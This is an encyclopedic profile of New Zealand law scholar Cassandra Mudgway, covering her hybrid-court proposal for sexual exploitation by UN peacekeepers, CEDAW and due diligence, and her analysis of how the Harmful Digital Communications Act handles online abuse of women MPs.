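# Cassandra Mudgway, New Zealand scholar of human rights law, gender-based violence and AI

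## Education, academic posts and teaching

Cassandra Mudgway is a New Zealand legal academic who works on international human rights law, mainly women's rights and gender-based violence. She is a senior lecturer in law at the University of Canterbury in Christchurch. Her early research was on sexual exploitation and abuse by United Nations peacekeepers. She later turned to the online abuse of women politicians, and more recently to sexualised deepfakes (realistic sexual images made or altered with AI) and AI regulation in general.

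The newer topics have put her in the news. According to the University of Canterbury's *2025 Faculty of Law Academic Staff Achievements & Out and About* (2026), she co-wrote an open letter calling for bipartisan AI regulation and contributed to an expert Q&A on AI risks for the Science Media Centre, which supplies journalists with scientific comment. In the same year she co-wrote an article on online safety regulation for the news site Newsroom. RNZ, the public broadcaster, interviewed her about a controversy over language in Parliament and about social media bans for young people. Journalists probably seek her out because most of this concerns law that politicians are still debating, and she has worked for about a decade on how law deals with sexual and gendered harm.

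### Degrees and posts

Mudgway earned her doctorate at Canterbury. In her thesis, *Sexual exploitation and abuse by UN peacekeepers* (2016), she argues for trying peacekeepers in a hybrid court, a criminal court that combines national and international judges, law or staff.

She was a lecturer by the following year, when she published a journal article on part of the same subject. The contributor's note to *Sexual exploitation by UN peacekeepers* lists her teaching subjects as legal reasoning and writing, constitutional law and international criminal law, but does not name a university. By March 2018 she was at Auckland University of Technology (AUT), which introduced her as one of its law academics in *New hybrid court model a way to deliver justice to victims* (2018). While there, she turned the thesis into a book, according to the New Zealand Law Society's *Hybrid court model could help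 UN tackle sexual abuse*. Routledge published it as *Sexual Exploitation and Abuse by UN Peacekeepers* (2019), with a biography that still placed her at AUT.

It is less clear when she returned to Canterbury. She signed a journal foreword as a senior lecturer there on 18 May 2022, so she returned within about three years of the book's publication. It is undocumented whether she first came back as a lecturer, the lower rank. She was still a senior lecturer in October 2023, when the University of Canterbury's *Campaign trail threats and abuse reinforce the need to protect NZ's women* (2023) publicised her article on that year's election. In 2025 she chaired a session on rights at a law and society conference, according to the LSAANZ (2025) timetable.

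### What she teaches

Mudgway teaches criminal law, evidence, and gender and the law at the University of Canterbury, according to *Tolerate online abuse or resign* (2024), the university's announcement of a public lecture she gave on women MPs.

A criminal offence is defined by particular conduct, usually combined with a mental element such as intention or knowledge. A court cannot convict someone whose conduct falls outside that definition, however much harm it did. Much of Mudgway's research starts from harms that do not fit existing offences well, or from offenders whom the obvious court has no power to try.

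Evidence law covers what a court may hear and how lawyers may question witnesses. In sexual cases, often the only witnesses are the two people involved, so these rules can decide both the verdict and how bad the trial is for the complainant. They also affect whether people report at all, because a well-drafted offence does little for victims who expect proving it to be worse than staying silent.

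Gender and the law is the course closest to her research interests, since it covers how legal rules affect people differently according to gender. International criminal law, which she taught in 2017, was more directly useful because it includes hybrid courts.

### The *New Zealand Women's Law Journal*

Mudgway was one of four editors-in-chief of a 2022 special edition of the *New Zealand Women's Law Journal* and also sat on the advisory board. The journal, whose Māori name is Te Aho Kawe Kaupapa Ture a ngā Wāhine, first appeared in 2017. Its editors describe it as the only academic publication in New Zealand devoted solely to feminist legal scholarship.

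That edition grew out of a symposium, "Law and Gender: Beyond Patriarchy", which Mudgway directed with Lida Ayoubi, a senior lecturer at AUT. The idea dated from 2018, but the pandemic delayed the event until February 2022, when it took place online with twelve presentations and almost 200 people registered. In their foreword, Mudgway and Ayoubi say they wanted the symposium because academic conferences tend to put questions of gender into a single panel, "over there", and because some voices dominate while others are missing. They wanted students and practising lawyers to present alongside academics, and personal experience to be part of the discussion.

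The published papers range from the unequal effects of the Canterbury earthquakes to financial abuse through property agreements between couples. The editors openly state that the papers were not peer reviewed, and explain that many people in the law find it hard to get into academic publishing. This is reasonable for a symposium record, but the papers carry less weight than the journal's ordinary articles as a result.

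At the end of the foreword, Mudgway and Ayoubi recount how panellists had mentioned the cost of work clothes as a barrier for young women entering the profession, particularly Māori and Pasifika women. A colleague from Canterbury took this up with the New Zealand Law Society, whose general manager agreed to raise it at a national meeting. Mudgway and Ayoubi offer this as evidence that stories can produce change, "albeit, a slow change".

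### Feminist legal theory, by way of an example

Feminist legal theory is the study of how law that looks neutral can rest on assumptions about men and women and disadvantage women as a result. One paper in the special edition, by Nadia Murray-Ragg, is about evidence of a woman's sexual history, which is a good example.

When a man on trial for rape says that the woman consented, his lawyer may want to ask her about earlier sexual partners. The ordinary rule of evidence seems even-handed, because either side may bring in whatever is relevant. Feminist scholars ask why the question seems relevant. Often it is because people assume that a woman who has said yes to other men is more likely to have said yes to this one, or is less believable when she says she did not. Feminist scholars also ask whom the rule affects most. Most complainants in rape trials are women, so a rule worded the same for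 both sexes exposes mainly women to this kind of questioning. New Zealand, like many countries, now restricts such evidence and requires a judge's permission for it.

Murray-Ragg considers a harder case, in which the defendant says that consensual strangulation during sex went wrong, and the woman is dead and cannot contradict what the court hears about her. Murray-Ragg calls for a consistent approach to sexual history evidence in fatal and non-fatal cases.

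A serious counterargument is that a defendant has a right to a fair trial, and that what two people had previously agreed to do together may bear on what they agreed to that night. Feminist theory does not remove this problem, but it requires the lawyer to say exactly what the evidence would prove instead of relying on an assumption about women.

Legal scholars in New Zealand have applied the same method on a larger scale. *Book review* (2019), in the *Women's Studies Journal*, describes *Feminist Judgments of Aotearoa New Zealand* as a collection of 25 judgments that its contributors rewrote from a feminist or mana wāhine perspective. Mana wāhine refers, roughly, to the authority and standing of Māori women, and the distinction between the two perspectives matters. Khylee Quince, then dean of AUT's law school, asked in her keynote at the 2022 symposium whether feminism is relevant to Māori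 women. She argued that mana, not gender, determined status in Māori society before colonisation, and that colonisation brought patriarchy. If she is right, a theory that treats women as one group with one history will misdescribe some of the women it is meant to help.

In the abstract of her thesis, Mudgway says that she applies "a feminist lens" to the options for holding peacekeepers to account.

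### The Yearbook review, and how treaties bind a state

Mudgway and Ayoubi worked together again on *International Human Rights Law* (2023), a survey of New Zealand's human rights practice in volume 18 of the *New Zealand Yearbook of International Law*. The yearbook is a refereed annual that has run since 2004, and each volume includes a "Year in Review" section on developments of particular interest to New Zealand (University of Canterbury, 2024). Volume 18, edited by Mehigan and Christian Riffel (Mehigan, 2022), covers 2020. Its human rights chapter discusses New Zealand's dealings with UN treaty committees and the Human Rights Council, and the work of the country's own Human Rights Commission.

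This kind of writing mostly records how human rights treaties operate in practice. A treaty is an agreement between states, and its duties bind only the states that ratify it, so a man who beats his wife commits a crime but does not breach a treaty. In New Zealand, ratification does not by itself change domestic law. Parliament has to legislate before courts can apply a treaty duty directly, although judges may use the treaty to help interpret existing statutes.

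Each of the main UN human rights treaties has a committee of independent experts, and states report to it every few years. The committee questions the government's representatives and then publishes its criticisms and recommendations as "concluding observations". Esterling (2019), in *International Human Rights Law*, the Yearbook's review of 2017, calls this process "constructive dialogue", the UN's own term. A committee may also ask what a government has done about its recommendations, and the 2020 chapter covers one such follow-up, from New Zealand to the committee on women's rights. If a government ignores the advice, no one can fine it or force it to comply. The pressure comes from publicity, and from lawyers and campaigners at home who quote the committee to ministers.

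### What CEDAW requires

The most important treaty for Mudgway's work is the Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women (CEDAW). The UN General Assembly adopted it in 1979 and New Zealand ratified it in 1985.

Article 1 defines discrimination as any distinction, exclusion or restriction on the basis of sex that has the effect or purpose of impairing women's enjoyment of their human rights. Because the effect alone is enough, discrimination does not have to be intentional. Article 2 requires states to stop discriminating themselves, pass laws against discrimination with sanctions where appropriate, and give women effective protection through the courts. Under article 2(e), they must also take "all appropriate measures" against discrimination by any person, organisation or enterprise, which extends the treaty to homes and workplaces, and arguably to privately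 owned websites.

Apart from an article on trafficking and prostitution, the text does not deal with violence. The CEDAW committee addressed this gap in 1992 in its General Recommendation 19, which defines gender-based violence as violence that is directed against a woman because she is a woman or that affects women disproportionately. The committee reasoned roughly that such violence prevents women from enjoying rights such as life, health and equal protection of the law, and that anything on the basis of sex that has this effect is discrimination under article 1. Gender-based violence is therefore discrimination, and every duty in article 2 applies to it, even though the drafters never said so.

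A general recommendation does not bind states in the way a treaty article does, and one can object that states ratified the treaty and not the committee's reading of it. But the committee's position soon gained wider support. The General Assembly adopted a declaration on violence against women in 1993, and treaties in the Americas, Africa and Europe later made duties about such violence binding. None of those regional treaties binds New Zealand, so the argument there still depends on CEDAW. Griffiths (2019), in *A Feminist Theory of State Responsibility for Violence Against Women*, credits the wider shift to some forty years of work by the transnational women's movement.

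The definition also leaves out men. In the notes to her 2017 article, Mudgway acknowledges that relying on CEDAW may leave male victims without protection. She tentatively answers that UN experts already explain violence against women partly as a performance of masculinity, which can also target men, so the committee could arguably take them into account. In wider usage, gender-based violence now covers violence against anyone because of their gender.

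### Due diligence

Private individuals commit most violence against women. The usual basis for holding a state responsible is "due diligence", meaning that the state answers for its own failure to take reasonable steps to prevent, investigate and punish the violence and to provide a remedy.

The leading authority is *Velásquez Rodríguez v. Honduras*, a 1988 judgment of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights about a student who disappeared. The court held that a state can be responsible for a private person's act if it failed to exercise due diligence to prevent the violation or respond to it. This is a duty of conduct, so a murder does not in itself prove a breach, as no police force can prevent every murder. The test is closer to whether the authorities did what they could about a risk they knew or should have known about.

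*Goekce v. Austria*, one of the CEDAW committee decisions that Mudgway cites, shows how this works. Şahide Goekce's husband had been violent for years, and the police knew it. Prosecutors turned down police requests to detain him. In December 2002 she called the emergency line, but no patrol car came, and a few hours later he shot her dead. The committee accepted that Austria had a comprehensive system of laws against domestic violence, but found that it had still breached its duty because the police knew or should have known that she was in serious danger and officials did not use their powers.

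Critics have noted, however, that the standard is vague. "Reasonable steps" leaves governments much room to say they did enough, and cases mostly arise after someone has died or been badly hurt. The main question in Griffiths's thesis is whether due diligence is a suitable tool for primary prevention, which means stopping violence before it starts. In 2015, Rashida Manjoo, then the UN's special rapporteur on violence against women, urged states to agree to specific legal obligations and proposed a dedicated body to monitor them.

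Human rights duties apply most clearly inside a state's borders, but the CEDAW committee said in General Recommendation 28 (2010) that states are responsible for actions affecting human rights whether or not the people affected are on their territory. Sutera (2020), in *Sexual Exploitation and Abuse in Peacekeeping*, also treats a state's liability for its agents and for failures of due diligence as extending beyond its territory, and examines whether the rules for countries that send troops on UN missions meet that standard.

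## Sexual abuse by UN peacekeepers

The UN has no army of its own, so it uses soldiers from member states, known as troop-contributing countries. Each country keeps the sole right to prosecute its own soldiers for crimes on a mission. Mudgway's thesis and book are about what to do when a country does not use that right and a soldier accused of rape or of trading food for sex goes home without facing trial.

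The UN has known about the problem for decades. In 2003 Secretary-General Kofi Annan introduced a "zero-tolerance" policy, and the UN later added training, curfews, out-of-bounds areas and local channels for complaints. The policy sets rules for conduct but does not give any court the power to try a soldier. *The Worst-Kept Open Secret*, an article in a Harvard student journal, reports that the UN still received roughly 2,000 allegations against peacekeepers between 2004 and 2014, and that only a few led to prosecutions.

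### Where a case breaks down

Suppose a soldier guarding a camp for displaced people in the Central African Republic tells a 20-year-old woman that her family will get its food ration if she has sex with him. She does, becomes pregnant, and reports him to the UN mission some months later.

Local police cannot charge a peacekeeping soldier accused of sexual abuse, because the standard status-of-forces agreement between the UN and the host country gives the soldier's own government exclusive criminal jurisdiction over him. The UN cannot charge him either, because it has no criminal courts. Mudgway told AUT that the most the UN can do is send him home.

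That leaves his own country to prosecute him. It has to pay for investigators to fly to the camp, find the woman again, hire an interpreter and collect evidence that a judge at home will accept. Even then, the prosecutor needs an offence to charge. Because the woman is an adult and the soldier did not use force, his country's law may not treat this as rape. Melanie O'Brien (2016) points out in *UN Peacekeepers and Sexual Exploitation and Abuse* that many countries have no specific offence of sexually exploiting an adult. Some would also have to extend their criminal law to acts abroad. The case can stop at any of these points, and the woman may never be told why.

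If he had threatened her with his rifle, the prosecutor would have an obvious offence to charge, but all the other difficulties would remain.

A mother seeking maintenance from a peacekeeper for their child has to prove he is the father, which usually requires a DNA test and help from his government. The UN has received about 800 paternity and child support claims involving its peace operations since 2006. About 500 are unresolved, and in 400 of those nobody has yet established paternity, according to Xinhua's *UN adds new accountability measures as 500 peacekeeper paternity claims remain unresolved* (2026).

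### The existing routes

In her thesis, Mudgway judges the options by three principles: people should see justice being done, the host state should have some ownership of the process, and the UN should lead it. The book covers the existing legal routes one chapter at a time, beginning with the agreement between the UN and the sending country.

A country supplies troops to the UN under a contract called a memorandum of understanding. Since 2007 the UN's model text has included an assurance that the government will exercise its jurisdiction over crimes by its soldiers. The contract sets no penalty if the government does nothing, and the government may well prefer to avoid an embarrassing trial. In 2017 the Secretary-General proposed a further compact with member states on sexual exploitation and abuse, but it is voluntary and, as Mudgway notes, would apply only to the states that sign it.

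**Human rights law.** In her 2017 article, Mudgway argues that survival sex, the trade in the hypothetical case, should count as violence against women, but that states currently have no obligation to respond to it. She then considers whether the CEDAW committee should fill the gap. A clear statement from the committee would help by giving campaigners a standard to hold a government to. But the duty of due diligence falls on states, and the committee cannot put a soldier on trial because it can only make recommendations.

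**State responsibility.** If a country breaks an international obligation by ignoring a complaint, other states or the UN can in principle demand that it comply and make amends. But it is hard to see who would, because the host government often depends on the mission for security and the UN depends on the sending country for troops.

Mudgway asks in the thesis whether the UN could or should sanction such countries. The nearest thing to a sanction is Resolution 2272, in which the Security Council asked the Secretary-General in March 2016 to remove whole contingents from countries that fail to hold offenders accountable, according to CRIN, a children's rights organisation. Removing a contingent puts pressure on its government, but it also takes peacekeepers away from people who need protection and returns the accused soldier to the country that failed to prosecute him.

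Host-state courts are the obvious place for a trial, since the witnesses are there and speak the language. But the status-of-forces agreement gives a soldier's own government exclusive jurisdiction. O'Brien explains that the UN can waive the immunity of civilian staff. It has no such power over soldiers under their government's jurisdiction. The rule has a decent reason behind it, because peacekeepers usually go where the courts have collapsed or were never independent, and few governments would leave their soldiers to be tried there.

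**The International Criminal Court (ICC)** in The Hague can try individuals, but only for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. A crime against humanity must be part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, and a war crime must be connected to an armed conflict. One soldier trading rations for sex would almost certainly meet neither test. O'Brien has argued that the court should prosecute peacekeepers whose conduct meets these tests, partly because they were sent to protect the people they abused. That could cover some of the worst cases, but it would leave out most of the conduct that concerns Mudgway.

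Her conclusion is that the UN should end the sending countries' exclusive jurisdiction.

### A series of hybrid courts

The UN and its partners have used hybrid courts, which have both local and international judges, in East Timor, Kosovo, Sierra Leone and Cambodia. Mudgway thinks their success has varied. She was not the first to suggest one for peacekeepers. Her 2017 notes cite a 2012 chapter by R. Burke that compares the ICC with a "tri-hybrid court".

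Mudgway proposes a separate court for each setting, all under a central UN administration. The UN would lead, but the host state would share ownership because the court would sit where the crime took place and employ local staff. Countries that send peacekeepers would cooperate within a clear structure, which in practice would have to cover handing over suspects, service records and evidence.

In the hypothetical case, the woman could give evidence in her own country, perhaps in her own language, before a panel that included local judges, and her neighbours could attend. A conviction in a military court on another continent might be just as sound legally, but she would be unlikely to hear about it. The best argument for the proposal is that it would let victims and their communities see justice done.

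The sending country could keep jurisdiction over its soldiers without that jurisdiction being *exclusive*. A court could step in only when the soldier's own government had failed to act within a set time, much as the ICC defers to genuine national proceedings. Governments would probably accept this more readily than a court that always had priority.

### Victims and "transformative" reparations

Victims would do more than give evidence in these courts, and Mudgway calls their inclusion an important feature. In Cambodia's hybrid court, for example, victims could join the case as civil parties, with their own lawyers, and ask for collective reparations.

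She also recommends reparations that are "targeted and transformative". Legal reparation normally aims to return someone to their situation before the wrong. For a woman who traded sex for food in a camp, that would mean returning to hunger and dependence on armed men. Transformative reparation aims to change the conditions that made the abuse possible. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights took this approach in 2009 in the *Cotton Field* case, about murdered women in Ciudad Juárez, Mexico, reasoning that restoring a situation of discrimination was not enough. Mudgway told AUT that remedies should be forward-looking and help dismantle an environment that supports gendered violence.

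This might mean medical care, child support and job training for an individual victim, and putting women in charge of handing out rations in the camp so that no soldier controls the supply.

But a convicted private cannot pay for any of this, so the UN or his government would have to. The UN created a trust fund for victims in 2016, but CRIN describes it as "desperately underfunded" and reports criticism that its money went to small community projects that did not explicitly address victims' needs. The word "targeted" in Mudgway's phrase therefore matters as much as the rest of it, since a sewing workshop for a whole district may be worthwhile but is not a remedy for a particular woman unless it reaches her.

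### Redefining sexual exploitation

The UN's 2003 rules, quoted in an LSE blog, define sexual exploitation as taking advantage, or trying to take advantage, of someone's vulnerability or trust, or of a difference in power, for sexual purposes. They define sexual abuse separately as physical intrusion of a sexual nature, by force or under unequal or coercive conditions.

The definition of exploitation is wide enough to cover a rape, a visit to a brothel and a love affair with a local teacher, because almost any peacekeeper has more power than almost anyone living near the base. NOREF's *Distinguishing between exploitative and non-exploitative sex involving UN peacekeepers* objects that the definition includes most sexual relationships as well as prostitution. Some feminist critics, several of whom Mudgway cites, worry that this treats local women as incapable of choosing for themselves.

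Mudgway recommends redrafting the definition to reflect what she sees as its main target, survival sex, which she describes in the 2017 article as sex in exchange for aid or assistance *already owed* to the local population. On this description, the soldier in the example wrongs the woman by demanding sex for a ration that already belongs to her. Her agreement is weak evidence of what she wanted, and the arrangement can be called exploitation without assuming that poor women cannot consent to sex.

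A narrow definition would also be more useful in court. People must be able to know in advance what criminal law forbids. "Differential power" is far too vague for that, but "withholding aid in order to obtain sex" could be an offence.

It would also leave people out. A soldier who pays a hungry woman with his own money has not withheld anything owed to her, so he might fall outside the definition, depending on the drafting, even though she may be just as desperate. McGill (2014), in *Survival Sex in Peacekeeping Economies*, objects more fundamentally that the zero-tolerance approach does not address the economic circumstances that lead people to survival sex. Mudgway's transformative reparations would partly address those circumstances, but only after the harm.

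### O'Brien's alternative

Published reviews of the book are hard to find. The most useful counterargument is probably in O'Brien's 2010 doctoral thesis, though she was making a different argument. She concluded that domestic prosecutions of peacekeepers are "far more likely and far more effective" than cases at the ICC, though she did not rule the ICC out. She did not compare domestic prosecutions with a hybrid court, but much of her reasoning applies there too. The sending country already has jurisdiction, courts and prisons, and it usually has the soldier, so nobody needs to negotiate a new institution.

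In 2016 she argued that governments should create offences that reflect the imbalance of power between peacekeeper and victim, apply them to acts abroad, and guarantee in their agreements with the UN that they will investigate and prosecute under those provisions instead of minor ones. She also wanted UN police to take witness statements on site and keep evidence secure, which would fix one of the worst weaknesses in the hypothetical case.

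But O'Brien says in the same article that sending states "are not investigating or prosecuting" these offences, though by then they had been giving the UN assurances about jurisdiction for years. O'Brien's later book, *Criminalising Peacekeepers* (2017), examines whether Australia and the United States can prosecute their own personnel. Both have well-funded legal systems and send very few troops on UN missions, so success there would not show that the large troop contributors could or would do the same.

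Mudgway's principles imply, in reply to O'Brien, that even an effective trial in the soldier's home country leaves the victim and her community watching from far away. That is true, but a distant conviction is still better than no trial. O'Brien's route, even if it brought only modest improvements in home countries, would do more good than a hybrid court that never opened.

### Consent and cost

So the proposal depends heavily on whether governments would agree to it. According to ICTJ, an organisation that works on justice after conflict, hybrid courts usually come out of negotiations between the UN and the host state, and domestic authorities are often reluctant to give up sovereignty. A peacekeeper court would also need the agreement of the country whose soldiers would be tried, and that country can refuse to send troops. O'Brien suggests that the UN has already been unwilling to upset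 countries that contribute troops for this reason.

Unless governments agreed in advance to surrender suspects, a court in Bangui or Kinshasa could also have nobody to try, however good its judges. Most allegations concern incidents more than two years old, according to the United Nations' *8th A4P+ Progress Report* (2026) on peacekeeping reform, and soldiers typically serve on a mission for a year or less. The accused will therefore usually be home by the time a victim comes forward, and many countries restrict or forbid the extradition of their own citizens.

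Money is a smaller obstacle, but still a significant one. Cambodia's court cost more than $300 million and convicted three people, but it dealt with the crimes of a whole regime, and a rape or survival sex case would be far simpler. Sharing an administration should also save money. A few courts could be enough, because two missions, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Central African Republic, accounted for 84 of the 102 allegations in UN peacekeeping and political missions in 2024, according to WHQR's *Sexual misconduct allegations in UN missions topped 100 in 2024* (2025). But those same missions had to cut their planned spending for 2025–26 by about 15 per cent, so this is a bad time to ask for a new court.

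### Since the book

Neither the UN nor any state appears to have set up a hybrid court for peacekeepers. Ainley and Kersten (2025), in *Hybrid justice*, describe an unexpected revival of hybrid courts over the past decade, and the Central African Republic has one for war crimes and crimes against humanity. But for peacekeepers, the UN has mostly relied on publicity, coordination and help for victims. It set up a special coordinator's office on sexual exploitation and abuse in 2016, according to its internal oversight office (OIOS, 2026). It also has a victims' rights advocate, and in November 2026 it announced a public tool that will show which paternity claims are progressing and which have stalled.

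This does not appear to have solved the problem. Missions reported 79 allegations in 2022 and 100 in 2023, according to Global Issues' *UN says 758 allegations of sexual exploitation and abuse reported in 2023* (2024); the 758 also covers UN agencies, partner organisations and forces outside UN command. The 102 allegations in 2024 involved 125 identified victims, 27 of them children. In 65 of the allegations, women who said they had been raped and had given birth were seeking child support.

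Reported allegations then fell in 2025, including those about recent incidents, which is somewhat encouraging. But reporting delays are so long that one better year is weak evidence of less abuse. Cuts to aid may also increase abuse, because soldiers have more power over people in camps when food is scarce. The United Nations reported that humanitarian funding fell by 26 per cent between October 2024 and October 2025, and warned of a much greater risk of exploitation.

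Governments still decide whether to prosecute their own soldiers, even governments with a poor record of doing so. The UN sent more than 100 Sri Lankan peacekeepers home from Haiti in 2007 over sexual exploitation, including of children. In July 2026 UN human rights experts wrote to Sri Lanka about its plan to send 1,132 personnel back to Haiti, this time to join a force that the Security Council has authorised to fight gangs. In the letter, which OHCHR (2026) published, they raised allegations that Sri Lanka lacked adequate screening and adequate accountability for past abuses by its personnel, including sexual violence. About 350 of the new contingent had reportedly already arrived.

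## Online abuse of women in politics

Since 2023 Mudgway has written a series of articles on the abuse of women politicians in New Zealand, mostly for The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. As in the peacekeeping cases, the harm is obvious but the police often have nobody to charge.

The first article was about the 2023 election campaign. The University of Canterbury said that during the campaign one candidate was slapped after a public debate, another's home was vandalised, and a third was jeered at for speaking te reo Māori, the Māori language. In April 2024 Mudgway gave a public lecture in Christchurch called "Tolerate Online Abuse or Resign: How the Law Fails Women MPs".

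### Why she calls it a human rights problem

Mudgway had made the argument behind that title three months earlier, in *Golriz Ghahraman's exit from politics shows the toll of online bullying*, for The Conversation. An MP who cannot get the law to stop the abuse must either endure it, despite her right to be free from gender-based violence, or resign and lose her right to take part in politics. New Zealand has accepted duties regarding both rights under treaties such as CEDAW, so Mudgway concludes that the government must prevent the abuse and provide a remedy, even though private individuals send the messages.

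She accepts that men in politics get abuse too, but she considers much of the abuse of women gender-based because of its content, such as sexualised threats and insults aimed at them as women. She wants the government to use the term "gender-based violence" because "trolling" and "cyberbullying" make the abuse sound minor. *Free to Lead* (2026), a briefing on online harm and women's leadership by the government's own Ministry for Women, also counts non-physical acts that harm someone verbally or emotionally as violence, though some readers will think that is the wrong word for a tweet. The more practical difficulty is that the term covers both a rape threat and a sexist jibe, which criminal law has to treat very differently.

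In announcing the lecture, the University of Canterbury listed Māori, Pacific, migrant, disabled and queer women as more likely to experience intense forms of abuse. If those women leave first, Parliament loses the members it already has fewest of. Voters can lose out even if nobody resigns, because those who stay may avoid certain subjects. In *Polls and trolls* (2025), Mudgway says that abuse tends to spike when public figures speak about racism, LGBTQIA+ rights or climate change.

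Ghahraman, a Green MP, had received a great deal of abuse since her election in 2017. But she resigned after allegations of shoplifting, and in her statement she blamed stress from her work in general. Her case is therefore weaker evidence that abuse drives women out of politics than the interviews behind Mudgway's next article.

### What eleven MPs told researchers

That article, *A damning study of online abuse of female MPs* (2025), responds to research led by Rhiannon Watson and Lucy Hammans, two psychiatry registrars at the University of Otago, Wellington. They invited every woman who was an MP in 2023 for an interview, and 11 accepted: five from Labour, four from National and two from the Greens, according to The Spinoff's *'No one prepares you for that'* (2025). Five had held party leadership positions. The interviews were semi-structured, so the researchers followed a list of topics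 but let participants raise others. They then looked for themes across the answers.

The University of Otago reported that all 11 women had experienced gender-based harassment and several had received death threats. Two described assaults with weapons. Another had a gun pointed at her at close range and only later learned that it was fake. One said that threats of rape "just get thrown about all the time". Some of the sexism came from other MPs, including three male colleagues who made sexual comments in a lift. The most severe effects the women described were flashbacks and thoughts of suicide. Two long-serving MPs said the abuse had contributed to their decision to retire.

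They also felt that the authorities did not take them seriously. One reported abuse to Parliament's security group, which concluded that she faced no threat. She was at home at the time, sobbing and unable to work. The security staff were presumably assessing the risk of a physical attack, and may have been right about that, but their conclusion did not help with the harm she had already suffered.

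Women made up about half of Parliament's 120 or so members in 2023, so most of those invited did not take part. This could skew the results either way, since the worst-affected MPs may have been especially willing or especially reluctant to talk. None of the 11 came from ACT or Te Pāti Māori. The researchers interviewed no men, so the study cannot show that women get more abuse than men. Several of the worst incidents happened in person, where better internet law would not have helped.

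An earlier Otago survey compared men and women. Of the 54 MPs who answered, 34 of them women, 98 per cent reported some form of harassment, 40 per cent threats of physical violence and 14 per cent threats of sexual violence, according to the NZ Herald. Women reported twice as many death threats as men and six times as many threats against their families, according to Waatea News' *Online harassment of wāhine MPs tracked* (2024). The gap is large, but these MPs were also volunteers, and the ratios are rough because only 20 were men.

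Several women in the interviews said the abuse eased when Jacinda Ardern resigned as prime minister in January 2023. The survey paper, *Stalking, harassment, gendered abuse, and violence towards politicians in the COVID-19 pandemic*, gives some support for this, reporting that up to her resignation, 241 of the 451 referrals to the national centre that assesses threats from people fixated on public figures involved her. The fiercest arguments over pandemic rules were also dying down around then, so her departure may not be the whole explanation.

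British evidence is similar. The regulator Ofcom interviewed 23 women politicians for *Experiences of online hate and abuse among women in politics* (2025), and some said that abuse had contributed to their withdrawal from political life. It is harder to show that abuse stops women from standing for office, because researchers would have to find people who never became candidates. Mudgway suggests that the fall in candidates for local office, particularly among Māori and women, may already be a sign of this effect. This is weak evidence, because council work has other drawbacks, including the pay.

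### How the Harmful Digital Communications Act works

Parliament passed the Act in 2015, mainly in response to cyberbullying. Under its ten "communication principles", a digital message should not, among other things, threaten or harass someone, be grossly offensive, make a false allegation, or denigrate a person because of their race, gender, sexual orientation or disability. The principles guide the complaints agency and the court, but breaching one is not in itself a crime.

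The complaints agency is Netsafe, a non-profit organisation. It can advise a victim, contact the sender or the website, and try to negotiate or persuade, but it cannot order anyone to do anything.

A victim who has been to Netsafe can apply to the District Court. She has to show that there has been a serious or repeated breach of a principle, or the threat of a serious one, and that it has caused or is likely to cause her harm, which the Act defines as "serious emotional distress". A judge can order the sender to take the material down, stop the conduct, not encourage others to do the same, or apologise. The judge can also order a website to remove material or to tell the court who is behind an anonymous account. Disobeying an order is an offence.

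Separately, the police can prosecute someone for causing harm by posting a digital communication, which includes sending a private message. They have to prove that:

1. the defendant posted the communication;
2. the defendant intended it to cause harm to the victim;
3. it would have harmed an ordinary reasonable person in the victim's position;
4. it did harm the victim.

The maximum penalty for an individual is two years in prison or a fine of $50,000. In deciding whether a message would cause harm, the court can consider how extreme the language was, whether the message was anonymous or repeated, how far it spread, and whether it was true. Parliament added a separate offence for intimate images in 2022.

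### Four hundred messages

Suppose an MP gives a speech about racism on a Friday, and by Monday she has 400 messages from 350 accounts, nearly all anonymous. Ten are threats to kill or rape her. Another 150 call her a slut or something similar. The rest tell her she is stupid and should resign.

The ten threats are the simplest part legally, because serious threats can be crimes under the Crimes Act 1961, whatever medium the sender uses. But the police still have to find the senders, and Mudgway points out that many use a VPN, a service that hides where they are connecting from.

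One of the other 390 messages came from a man who wrote "resign, you stupid cow", and the police have somehow identified him. He will say that he was angry about the speech and wanted her to resign, which is not the same as intending to cause serious emotional distress. His lawyer will say that an ordinary person in an MP's position would shrug it off. The prosecutor also has to prove that this message harmed her, when it was the 217th and she may have stopped reading at 50. She may be in a terrible state by Monday, but the prosecutor could not prove that he, or any of the others who sent a single insult, caused it.

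Civil proceedings have the same problem. She could in theory ask the court to identify the owners of 350 accounts and make orders against them, but nobody would do this in practice, and the owners could immediately open new accounts.

Mudgway is right that the Act does not suit what she calls "volumetric" harassment, in which many people coordinate to overwhelm someone with messages. Susanna Every-Palmer, the senior researcher on the interview study, makes much the same criticism, that the Act treats comments individually and ignores their cumulative effect. But Mudgway overstates a little when she says the Act was designed for a single known perpetrator. One of its principles is against inciting others to send harmful messages, and courts can order a ringleader to stop doing so and can take repetition into account. If a popular account had set off the MP's bad weekend and she knew who ran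 it, the Act could be of real use against that person, though it would do little about the other 349.

### What she would change

Mudgway proposes a new offence for people who join in group abuse online and new duties for the companies. She points to the European Union as an example for the offence. In 2024 it told its member states to criminalise joining with others to publicly threaten or insult someone online, when this is likely to cause serious psychological harm. A prosecutor would no longer have to trace the victim's distress to one message. The police would still have to identify the people involved, and Mudgway also wants more money for police investigations.

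The duties for companies are probably more important, since they do not depend on finding the senders. New Zealand currently relies on a voluntary code, which Meta, Google, TikTok, Twitch and X have signed. In *Online violence and misogyny are still on the rise* (2025), Mudgway objects that nobody can enforce the code, that it does not mention volumetric attacks, and that it leaves much of the blocking and reporting to users. If a company breaks the code, an oversight committee can at most remove the company from the list of signatories.

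Mudgway prefers the approach of Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, under which companies must assess and reduce the risks on their services or face large fines. New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs had proposed a similar system with an independent regulator, and the department's review prompted her journal article *Patriarchy online* (2024), which compares the laws of New Zealand, Britain and Australia. The coalition government dropped the proposal in 2024. Mudgway wants ministers to revive it and also require platforms to challenge harmful gender stereotypes embedded in their services.

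Adopting Britain's rules would only partly help the MP with 400 messages. For adults, those rules mostly cover illegal content, though the largest services must also offer tools that let users filter some legal content. The ten threats would probably be removed faster. Most of the insults would be lawful and could stay up, but she might not have to see them.

### Free expression

MPs have power over everyone else, and people need to be able to tell them, even rudely, that they are doing a bad job. A law against mass harassment puts this at risk. If the government cuts a benefit and 10,000 furious people write to the minister, she may well find it overwhelming, but each of them has acted lawfully. It seems wrong for one of those messages to become a crime because so many other people had the same idea, especially when the sender could not have known how many others would write.

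Placing duties on companies has its own risks. A platform that faces a large fine for leaving up abuse, but no penalty for deleting legitimate posts, will delete too much. It will delete some angry posts that the women Mudgway wants to protect have written about racism and sexism.

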